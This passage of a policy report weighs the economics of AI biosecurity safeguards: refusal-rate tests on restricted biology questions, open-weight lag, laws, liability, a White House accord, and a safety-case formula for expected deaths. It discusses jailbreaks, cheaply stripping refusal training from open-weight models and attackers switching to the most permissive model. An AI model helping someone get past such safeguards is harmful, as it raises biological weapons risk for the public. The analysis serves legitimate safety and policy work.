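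Attackers also have to physically make what an AI tool designs, which the National Academies found was still a significant barrier. Defenders do not need a separate defence against every pathogen. If attackers released three different airborne viruses, developers might need three vaccines, but the same respirators and air filters would reduce the spread of all of them. Attackers are therefore likely to have the greatest advantage over defences that begin only after someone has identified the pathogen.

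Nobody has measured whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. OpenAI wants AI to strengthen preparedness faster than it increases risk, but its plan includes no measure of either. Scharfman and Strahle think current defences are inadequate, but they consider the problem highly tractable and want more people to build better ones. If attackers do have the advantage, the case is stronger for both withholding dangerous help and building better defences.

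### Free credits and commercial interests

Model credits cost a company less than their face value. If serving a model costs OpenAI 40% of what it charges, £100 million of credits would cost it £40 million. Credits can also turn their recipients into paying customers, because a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's model may find it expensive to switch. Buntz notes that Rosalind Biodefense extends OpenAI's presence in government, where the company already has a $200 million pilot with the US Defense Department.

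The help can be useful despite a commercial motive, since the British lab would have needed to buy a lot of AI services anyway. But credits are worth their full price to the lab only if it would have spent that much on the same models. If it would have spent £20 million on them and the rest on sequencing or trials, it would be better off with cash. Having several companies involved makes the lab less dependent on any one of them. If the lab published how many credits it uses, and for what, that would show how much of the £200 million was useful.

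### Defenders need sensitive knowledge

Vaccine designers may need to know which changes would help a virus escape immunity, and safeguards restrict this kind of question. Access tiers can give vetted defenders many of these answers, though OpenAI does not allow its biodefence programme to be used for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. Much defensive work needs no sensitive knowledge. An engineer can compare air filters without knowing how to alter a virus, and a health agency can plan vaccine distribution with an ordinary AI model.

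### Measuring days saved

In its plan, OpenAI asks for evidence that separates promising demonstrations from validated progress, but it sets no numerical targets. For detection, the obvious measures are the number of days between a pathogen's arrival and a correct alert, and the number of false alarms. Researchers could test both without waiting for an epidemic. They could add harmless genetic material to some wastewater samples without telling the analysts, then compare teams that had AI with teams that did not. If infections double every four days, an alert three days earlier would come when about 40% fewer people had been infected.

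For vaccines, developers could publish the time from genetic sequence to candidate, first human dose, authorisation and delivery of the first million doses. Separate figures would show whether a month saved in design got doses to patients sooner or was lost waiting for a factory. The British lab would need to record how long each step takes now, before its scientists start using the credits.

Cleaner air is the easiest defence to test. Researchers could install filters in randomly chosen schools or care homes and count respiratory infections over a winter. Ordinary colds and flu would supply enough cases to measure the effect.

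## The incentives for and against investing in safeguards

Most of the loss from an epidemic would fall on people outside the company whose model helped cause it. Economists call this an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 million and prevents an expected loss of $10 million, of which the company would bear $1 million. The company loses $1 million by investing, while society gains $8 million. If liability makes the company bear $3 million of the expected loss, it gains $1 million by investing.

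In this example, the company will invest if it bears more than a fifth of the loss. Even with no liability, it would buy a safeguard that cost 0.5, because that is less than the 1 it stands to lose. But it would not fund safeguards that cost between 1 and 10, even though they would be worth the money to society.

The benefits of useful biology research also go mostly to people outside the company. When a model helps a laboratory find a vaccine, the company collects a subscription fee and patients get nearly all the remaining benefit. A company focused only on revenue may therefore spend too little both on stopping attackers and on reducing false refusals for virologists, who are a tiny share of its customers.

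### Rivals, customers and scarce chips

If a new model would earn $50 million a week more than the old one, delaying it four weeks to repair a safeguard costs the company $200 million, and more if some customers leave for good. A safeguard costs a company less when its competitors have to adopt it too, because fewer customers leave when they have no better model to switch to.

Some safety policies allow for this openly. OpenAI's policy, as AI Lab Watch quoted it in 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether it adopted them could depend on whether other companies did.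 xAI had no such clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's last condition limits this by preventing the company from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. The Google DeepMind passage sets no similar minimum.

Customers notice when a safeguard refuses their requests, but any attack it prevents goes unnoticed. A company under pressure from complaints can loosen a safeguard within weeks, and outsiders may not find out unless someone tests the model again. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models twice, asking the same 398 restricted biology questions in May 2026 and again on 2 July.

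| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Each of the four models answered almost the same share of harmless questions both times, so the lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and Grok did little to help customers with ordinary biology questions. The lower rates may have pleased scientists who work on the restricted topics. The results don't show whether either company loosened its safeguards on purpose.

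Safeguards cost more when computing power is scarce, which adds to the pressure against investing in them. Demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress. If a company pays $1 to run a unit of computing and sells it for $3, a classifier that uses five units costs $5 while the company has spare chips. Once customers want every chip, the same classifier costs $15 in lost sales. Even the low overheads that Anthropic now reports for its classifiers become more expensive during a shortage.

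Inside a company, the benefits of a safeguard are hard to prove. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without an attack rises only from 82% to 90%, which is too small a difference for managers to tell whether the spending worked. By contrast, a team that removes a thousand false refusals can show its result within a week. Adversarial tests partly solve this problem by giving safety staff a number to report. But relying on them favours safeguards that are easy to test, such as classifiers, over work like preparing with the police for a case that may never arise.

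### When an attacker can switch models

A company might doubt that its safeguards are worth these costs if an attacker can use another model. How much a safeguard prevents depends on how many blocked users switch and how useful the other model is to them. Suppose 100 malicious users would each get one unit of help from a company's model, and a safeguard blocks 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 switch to a model half as useful, they recover 30 units, so the safeguard still removes 60 of the original 100. If all 90 switch to a model that is 95% as useful, it removes only 4.5.

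Finding a more permissive model takes little skill. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, whose refusal rates on the restricted questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive, answered 379 of the 398 questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused most often, at 47.1%, while three models from the French company Mistral refused about one question in ten.

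Attackers who avoided the open-weight models could still get answers to restricted questions. In July, the four models in the table together answered about 60% of the restricted questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three didn't. On this measure, Anthropic's strictness made no difference to someone willing to try all four.

Safeguards also differ in how well they withstand attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues found that the cost of defeating safeguards differs more than a hundredfold between leading models.

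Users do switch models in practice. The operator who relayed requests to Claude from an unsupported region sent the ones it refused to a more permissive model. But Marshall and colleagues measured whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct. Novices in the Active Site trial often failed because they followed plausible but wrong advice, so someone who moves to a weaker model may get an answer to every question and still end up with a plan that doesn't work. An expert who can spot the mistakes loses less by switching.

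The value of one company's safeguard also depends on what the other companies have already done. If three equally good models are available, guarding two of them does little to stop a determined attacker, who can use the third, so most of the benefit comes when the last model is guarded. Before the others act, each company can correctly claim that its own safeguard would change almost nothing, and if all three reason this way, none of them acts. A rule that applied to all three would prevent far more harm than any of them could expect to prevent alone, which is the best argument for common standards. That argument fails when an equally capable open-weight model is already available.

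### The four-month lag

According to an Epoch AI estimate published around the start of June, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of general ability, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

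Some evidence suggests the lag could be shorter for biology. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already had open-weight models that did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But this is a single test from 2025, and it may miss differences that matter in longer work.

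Newer open models may also have narrowed the general gap with closed models. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the lead of closed models at less than a year, so the lag could be longer than four months.

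The lag may mean that safeguards on closed models provide very little protection. A group that needs two years to plan an attack can wait four months for an open model, remove its refusal training and ask whatever it likes. The company will have annoyed biologists and paid for classifiers that barely delayed the group.

On the other reading, the lag gives defenders time and keeps the most capable models out of attackers' hands. When open models reach today's level, closed models will have moved on, so people using unguarded models will still be about four months behind. The benefit depends on how fast the risk grows as models improve. If the risk from an unguarded leading model doubled every year, keeping attackers on a model four months older would remove about 21% of it. The lag would remove half if that risk doubled every four months, and none if newer models were no more dangerous than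 older ones.

The pessimistic reading fits known weapons better, because open models may soon offer a novice most of the help that a closed model could. The optimistic reading fits novel weapons, where an expert gains most from the best model available and each advance may matter. In both cases, four months is short compared with the time defences take. The new US rules on DNA screening take full effect almost eleven months after their announcement, and a safeguard that provided four extra months would cover little more than a third of that time. But better screening software or an agreed emergency contact could be ready in time if somebody started work when the closed model came out.

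The lag also affects what developers of open models can claim. They often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the risk from existing models and other technologies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains this approach but warns that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the total risk would rise by 63%.

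### What the law requires

Laws can give a company more reason to invest in safeguards by penalizing it for neglecting them or by requiring its rivals to adopt the same ones. The main European and American AI laws cover biological weapons, but they differ in how much they require beyond publishing a plan.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
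| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the EU law in this table requires a company to reduce the risk. A company can show it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four risks every signatory must address. California and New York mostly require disclosure. Neither sets a minimum standard for classifiers or specifies when a company must hold back a model, though both can punish a company that breaks its own published plan.

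The fines differ even more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum is $600 million. If adequate safeguards cost $20 million a year, they would be worth the expense if they prevented a 3.4% annual chance of that fine. Avoiding a single California fine would not justify the expense, even if the fine were otherwise certain, so California's law has to work mainly through publicity or fines for several violations at once.

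SB 53 may also reward vague promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would violate a company's own plan. A company could break a promise to test its classifiers every month, but probably not a promise of "appropriate" testing. Stronger promises are feasible, because a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each point would score 54% on their scale, three times the median.

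Illinois has an audit law. Readers of a company's published plan can judge what it promised, but they need an auditor to check what it did. Only confirming that the right documents exist would add little, so for biology the auditor would need access to the classifiers, the results of sensitive tests and people qualified to interpret them.

These laws have less reach over the models that make substitution easy. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which puts its developer under stricter duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all open-weight models from Chinese developers, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly half the EU threshold. For now,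 the strictest duties fall on the companies that already have the strongest safeguards, though the European Commission can extend the EU's stricter duties to smaller models, and newer open models may be large enough to qualify anyway.

### Liability and insurance

Liability would apply to a company of any size, but only after the harm occurs. In an ordinary American negligence case, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Causation is harder to prove when an attacker's crime led to the loss. The company could argue that the attacker chose to commit the crime and that another model would have given the same help. When attackers can easily switch to another model, safeguards therefore prevent less harm and companies have less legal incentive to invest in them.

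A company also cannot pay more than it has. If an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage and the company was worth $200 billion, it could bear at most a fifth of the loss. In the opening example, that is 2 out of 10, which equals the cost of the safeguard. If victims won only half their cases, the company's expected share would fall to 1, and it would again lose by investing. Liability alone can therefore give companies too little reason to prevent the disasters that biosecurity is meant to prevent, though it works better for smaller ones.

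Compulsory insurance could help by turning a rare loss into an annual premium. If a safeguard cut the premium by more than it cost, the company would install it. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are none for this risk. Forecasts of a major outbreak also differ so widely that an insurer would probably charge far too much or too little, or exclude the risk. If the premium were the same with or without safeguards, insurance would weaken the incentive to install them, because the company could save the cost of safeguards and still pass its losses to the insurer.

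Liability can also push a company too far towards refusal. Victims of an attack could sue, but the families of people who died because a vaccine arrived late would rarely know that an AI's refusal to answer a question had contributed to the delay. A company facing large claims for the first kind of harm and none for the second would have reason to block virology questions altogether. A court or legislature could reduce this risk by treating a well-tested classifier and a working access tier as evidence of reasonable care.

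### Business customers, staff and reputation

Most business customers never ask about pathogens, so strict biology safeguards have little effect, good or bad, on an AI company's sales to banks or law firms. Drug companies and research institutes care much more. They want access to sensitive biology and few false refusals, which gives an AI company a commercial reason to build precise classifiers and vet customers quickly. Businesses that build products on a model may also worry about inheriting its legal risks, and some might pay for evidence that it is safe. Unless that evidence is easy to compare across models, an AI company can satisfy them with confident claims in a sales document.

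Staff have disproportionate influence because few people can train leading models and rivals want to hire those who can. A company that lost ten such researchers over a neglected safeguard could easily lose more than the safeguard would have cost. But many of them own shares in the company, so they gain personally from fast growth. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which makes it a little harder for a company to hide a neglected safeguard.

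Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Marshall and colleagues hope to use this effect through a public tracker that shows how often each model refuses dangerous questions and how often it answers harmless ones. A company whose model refused everything would do badly on the second measure. Direct questions can miss a safeguard that fails under attack, so adversarial tests are needed alongside the tracker.

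If one company's model helped cause an epidemic, the whole industry's reputation would suffer, and governments would probably restrict every AI company, including the careful ones. Careful companies therefore have a selfish reason to help their rivals improve their safeguards. They could share their test questions and classifier methods, or lobby for rules that bind everyone. A company with good classifiers would also gain commercially from such rules, because its rivals would have to start paying for something it already has.

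### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary accord over rules. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, including in biology, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. The accord also provides for an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing.

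On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

These steps would fill real gaps. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. But a company that ignores the accord faces no fine. Panjabi objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. A signatory could meet every deadline with standards it wrote itself and an auditor it chose.

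The accord also does little about substitution, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral have not signed it. It could still change the incentives of the six companies that have, particularly if they publish the audit findings. Insurers could then use the findings to set premiums, business customers could compare suppliers, and a court could ask why a company had ignored a warning. If only each company's board sees the findings, the pressure to act on them will come from directors who also answer to shareholders for the release date.

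## How to rank the interventions

A company that decides to spend more on biosecurity still has to choose between measures as different as a classifier and an outbreak-detection network. To compare them, it has to ask the same questions about each.

### Seven criteria

The most important criterion is a measure's marginal effect, which is how much risk it removes given everything already in place. Expected deaths prevented per year is a convenient unit for this.

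Cost includes computing, equipment and staff, and the most visible part isn't always the largest. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a think-tank paper on DNA screening, notes that the software is fairly cheap to use, while skilled staff to review flagged sequences can cost more. A measure can also block or delay research, or make a model refuse scientists so often that they stop using it. These lost benefits rarely appear in a budget.

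Speed matters because the risk may grow while a company is still building its defences. RAND (2026) warns that some safeguards will take years to build and test, so a company that waits until the danger is undeniable will not have them ready.

Resistance to attack is the effort needed to defeat a measure. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models about as capable as the leading closed ones and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their safeguards. Refusal training on such a model can do well in an ordinary test and still give almost no protection against someone willing to tamper with it.

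Reversibility is how easily a company can correct a mistake. Classifiers do well on this criterion, while releasing a model's weights does badly.

The last criterion is which attackers a measure stops. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow a sophisticated state weapons programme, though early detection and attribution (working out who was responsible) might deter one.

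A company should multiply several of the criteria together rather than score each measure out of ten on every criterion and add up the scores. Adding would often give a misleading ranking, because a safeguard that is cheap, quick and easy to reverse would score well even if it stopped nobody. If a measure would stop 60% of attempts but has only a one-in-three chance of being ready in time, it stops 20% on average, so a measure that stops 30% and is certain to be ready is better. Once the company has estimated the expected deaths prevented in this way, it can subtract the cost and the lost benefits.

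### Why the order of the layers matters

Suppose one layer of protection stops 80% of attempts and a second, independent layer stops 50%. Of 100 attempts, the first layer lets 20 through and the second stops half of those, so together they stop 90%. The second layer adds only 10 percentage points, although it stops 50% when tested alone. If the company had built the 50% layer first, the 80% layer would have added 40 points instead of 80.

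The combined protection is the same whichever layer is added first, so a company deciding what to cut should compare the losses from removing each layer from the finished system. Removing the stronger layer would lose 40 points of protection, and removing the weaker one would lose 10. The weaker layer may still be worth paying for, because it halves the number of attempts that get through.

In practice, layers of safeguards are rarely independent. A person who can get past one classifier is probably good at getting past others, and two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same requests. Someone with stolen credentials from an approved laboratory may avoid both the identity check and the stricter classifier. A company under commercial pressure may loosen several safeguards at once.

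The effect can be large even when the layers fail independently within each group of attackers. In the hypothetical example in the table below, novices make 80 of 100 attempts and skilled attackers make 20. The first classifier stops 95% of novices and 20% of skilled attackers, while the second stops 60% and 10%. The investigators review only expert users and stop half of the skilled attackers.

| Layer | Novices stopped, if used alone | Skilled people stopped, if used alone | Total stopped alone | Extra attempts stopped after the first classifier |
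|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 76 | 4 | 80 | – |
| Second classifier | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |
| Investigators | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The second classifier adds 4 points instead of the 10 we would expect if the two layers were independent, because most of the people who get past the first one are skilled. The investigators stop far fewer people than the second classifier when each works alone, so a ranking based on separate tests would put them last. But they add twice as much as the second classifier does when a company already has the first.

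Layers can also strengthen each other. A classifier that blocks help with evading DNA screening makes the screening more effective. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes someone who tries several AI models, asks different DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each company sees something ambiguous, and the pattern appears only when they combine what they know. A system for sharing warnings would stop nobody on its own, but it could make several other measures work better.

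### Three attempts at ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached particular levels of ability. The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

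In another part of the survey, participants supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if two measures were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the first as a requirement that leading models have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The second was a legal duty in major economies for DNA and RNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

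The survey has the advantage of expressing the effect of safeguards as a change in risk. But participants judged only those two measures, and the first combines closed weights with jailbreak protection, which a company would want to compare. A developer that keeps weights closed gives up the advantages of open release, while jailbreak protection mostly requires computing power and staff.

Conditional forecasts also require caution. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If their forecasts had been consistent, later estimates of the risk should have been close to 1.5%. Instead, the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different group, but their question was slightly broader, which should have raised their estimate. The two surveys' estimates were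 much closer for practical skill. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which half of the participants completed the core laboratory tasks, the median was 1.3%, almost the same as the earlier 1.25%. The figures for practical laboratory skill therefore look safer to use in calculations than those for test scores.

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, took a different approach. They collected proposals from earlier reports, most of which had covered only one or a few measures, and arranged them by the steps in making a biological threat with AI. They judged each by its likely feasibility and impact, then recommended developing seven strategies:

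- unlearning and other ways to remove information from models
- classifiers for the requests and outputs of biological design tools
- AI agents that work on biosecurity
- rewards for people who report safety flaws
- better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment
- better disease surveillance and attribution of attacks
- checks on the records behind a design before anyone synthesises the DNA.

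Feasibility matters because even an excellent measure prevents no deaths if nobody can build it. But the list is a guide to what should be developed next, not to what prevents the most harm. It omits classifiers for chatbots, possibly because leading companies already use them, so a company that used the list to decide what to cut could make a serious mistake.

RAND's August 2026 strategy, whose lead author was Guerra, contains nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. Two detect misuse by monitoring AI models in real time and sharing warning signs. The other three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks. The researchers considered what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then asked which measures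 would hinder them.

RAND does not rank the nine interventions, so a company that can fund only two still has to choose. It does match them to types of attackers. A person with few resources may fail if they can't get information or materials, while a state can often work around such barriers and may have to be deterred. RAND also finds that several of the interventions lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, so part of their value depends on foreign governments.

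### Where the rankings disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought two measures would remove almost all the extra risk in their scenario, whereas RAND recommends nine, mainly because they considered different dangers. The survey question concerned non-experts who could make a known virus. RAND included states, and in a RAND podcast (2026) Guerra discusses the report's focus on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Screening and chatbot safeguards look much more effective against non-experts making a known virus than against the dangers RAND considered.

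Dettman and colleagues and Guerra disagree more directly about removing knowledge from models. Dettman and colleagues devoted five of their twelve individual measures to it. Guerra considers tamper-resistant safeguards ideal but is unsure whether anyone will ever achieve them. The evidence on unlearning supports her caution more than the evidence on data filtering does, so the case for these measures depends heavily on which one a developer is considering.

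A fourth opinion would change the order more than any of these. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineering researcher for War on the Rocks, argues that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones, and that attackers still need supplies. On that view, the near-term danger resembles natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and the most important defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. If this is right, vaccines and surveillance should come first. They would rank lower if AI made entirely new viruses possible, though general protection such as respirators would still be useful.

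Experts agree more on the need for several layers of defence than on which to build first. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported that participants in its discussions agreed on layered defences even though they lacked good measurements of uplift. That agreement doesn't help much in deciding how to divide a budget. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose 22 participants went a little further by also identifying how each of their proposals might fail and what it depended on.

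A ranking can change when one intervention depends on another. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI developers need information from the government about biological threats to build meaningful safeguards. If a company's classifier is weak because its staff don't know what to look for, an agreement with a health or security agency may improve it more than extra computing power would.

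### Turning test results into expected deaths

Companies usually report how well a safeguard resists testers, which doesn't directly show how many deaths it prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

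Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases from control cases. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill but argues that safeguards keep people from using it. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a control case for a company that serves a model from its own computers.

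The company has experts write a set of dangerous requests representing what an attacker would need. Skilled testers try to get answers, and the company records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes. A separate group tries to open new accounts after a ban, which shows how much time a ban would add. The company then estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get any given number of answers.

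The next step converts this effort into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *R* is the expected harm per year, *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the harm from a successful attack. *p(t)* is the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

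Safeguards change *p(t)* by making attackers spend extra time. If someone needs *r* answers and could obtain *Q* a day from an unprotected model, the work takes *r/Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E(r)* days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after both:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so an unprotected model would provide them in 30 days. Getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, making 120 in total. Ten people a year make an attempt, of whom 60% would work for 30 days but only 10% would work for 120. Those who finish have a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000, and those who give up have none. Expected deaths are therefore 600 a year without safeguards and 100 with them. If 40 deaths a year would be expected had the company never released the model, the safeguards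 reduce the model's uplift, meaning the expected deaths it adds, from 560 a year to 60.

This method lets a company compare very different measures in the same unit. Classifiers and identity checks increase *E(r)*. Clymer and colleagues note that defences in society reduce either an attack's chance of success or the harm it does if it succeeds. Data filtering would make the unprotected model less useful. The baseline can also include rivals' models, so a company doesn't claim credit for withholding help that is available elsewhere.

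The method also tests whether a company could respond quickly enough. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to pass the company's limit because attackers still needed time to carry out an attack. A company that could repair the safeguards or restrict the model within one month would have stayed below the limit. The developer of an open-weight model has neither option, so it would have to make an inability case, showing that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even after other people retrain it.

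Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they admit that some of its assumptions are false, such as that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not safeguards are present. The model covers only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It is poorly suited to cases where a few answers could cause great harm or an attack could happen within days. A company can choose cautious inputs to allow for the uncertainty, but if every input is cautious, the result may exaggerate the danger and lead to unnecessary restrictions.

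### A break-even calculation

The survey results allow a rough check on whether safeguards are worth their cost. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the two measures together cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, the benefit would be $8.5 billion a year.

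If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models for customers, its classifiers would cost $500 million at the 5% that Amodei has reported for some Anthropic models, or $100 million at Anthropic's newer estimate of about 1%. To break even, the company's safeguards would have to account for 5.9% of the total reduction in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

The same result can be expressed without the survey. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $100 million safeguard must prevent ten expected deaths a year to justify its cost. It would do that if it cut the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by one in 10,000.

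To find out whether a company's safeguards could account for 6% of the reduction, we would want separate figures for jailbreak protection and DNA screening, but the Forecasting Research Institute's written findings include only a combined figure. We can illustrate a split by assuming that the two measures work independently and equally well on the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the 0.3% baseline. Either measure alone would then reduce the annual risk to about 0.61%, and both together would reduce it to 0.4%. Adding jailbreak protection to screening would therefore lower the risk by about 0.21 points, roughly a quarter of the total reduction.

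That quarter comes from protecting every leading company's models. If one company accounted for a fifth of it, its safeguards would provide about 5% of the total reduction. They would not quite break even if they cost $500 million, but would be worth about four times their cost at $100 million. Under these assumptions, making classifiers cheaper matters as much as making them more effective.

The inputs could easily be wrong, so the next table changes some of them. For a smaller uplift, it uses the 0.7% risk that Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave if models made novices five times as likely to succeed, and assumes the two measures remove the same share of the added risk as before. For a larger death toll, it uses the average of 2.5 million deaths that Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated from past epidemics. For substitution, it assumes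 90% of the attackers the company blocks get equally good help elsewhere.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths the two measures prevent each year | Share needed at $500 million | Share needed at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scenario, 100,000 deaths | 850 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Smaller uplift | about 360 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 2.5 million deaths | 21,250 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Survey scenario with 90% substitution | 850 | 59% | 12% |
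| Smaller uplift with 90% substitution | about 360 | 140% | 28% |

The last two rows show the share that the company's safeguards would have to provide to break even, before accounting for anyone who switches to another model. A share above 100% means they could not break even. No amount of spending on classifiers would be worthwhile if models gave no uplift, or if every blocked attacker could switch without any loss.

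The death toll has the largest effect. The survey asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so using exactly 100,000 understates the benefit. Righetti built a separate model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. In his simulations, expected deaths rose by 12,000 a year, a loss of about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were lower, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

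Righetti's model also shows that the risk grows more slowly than the number of people with the laboratory skill to make a virus. In his scenario, that number rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because many of the extra people are less likely to attempt an attack than the trained biologists who could already make a virus.

These results are illustrative. The 90% range for Righetti's higher estimate runs from 0.15% to nearly 13% a year, so it includes both a negligible increase and a disastrous one. The calculation also leaves out safety staff and lost research. If a $100 million safeguard delayed treatments that would have saved 40 lives a year, it would have to prevent 50 expected deaths instead of ten. Because the calculation compares total cost with total benefit, it doesn't show whether a company should spend more. If most of the benefit came from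 the first $50 million, the second $50 million could be a poor investment even though the whole programme was a good one.

### The four interventions compared

The table applies the seven criteria to the four interventions. The entries on marginal effect are judgements based on the available evidence, because nobody has measured all four in the same study.

| Criterion | Classifiers | Access tiers | Removing knowledge in training | Defensive applications |
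|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect | Large for an unprotected closed model, small for another similar classifier | Moderate where they restrict material that is now public | Small for a well-protected closed model, larger for an open-weight one | Potentially large, with little overlap with the others |
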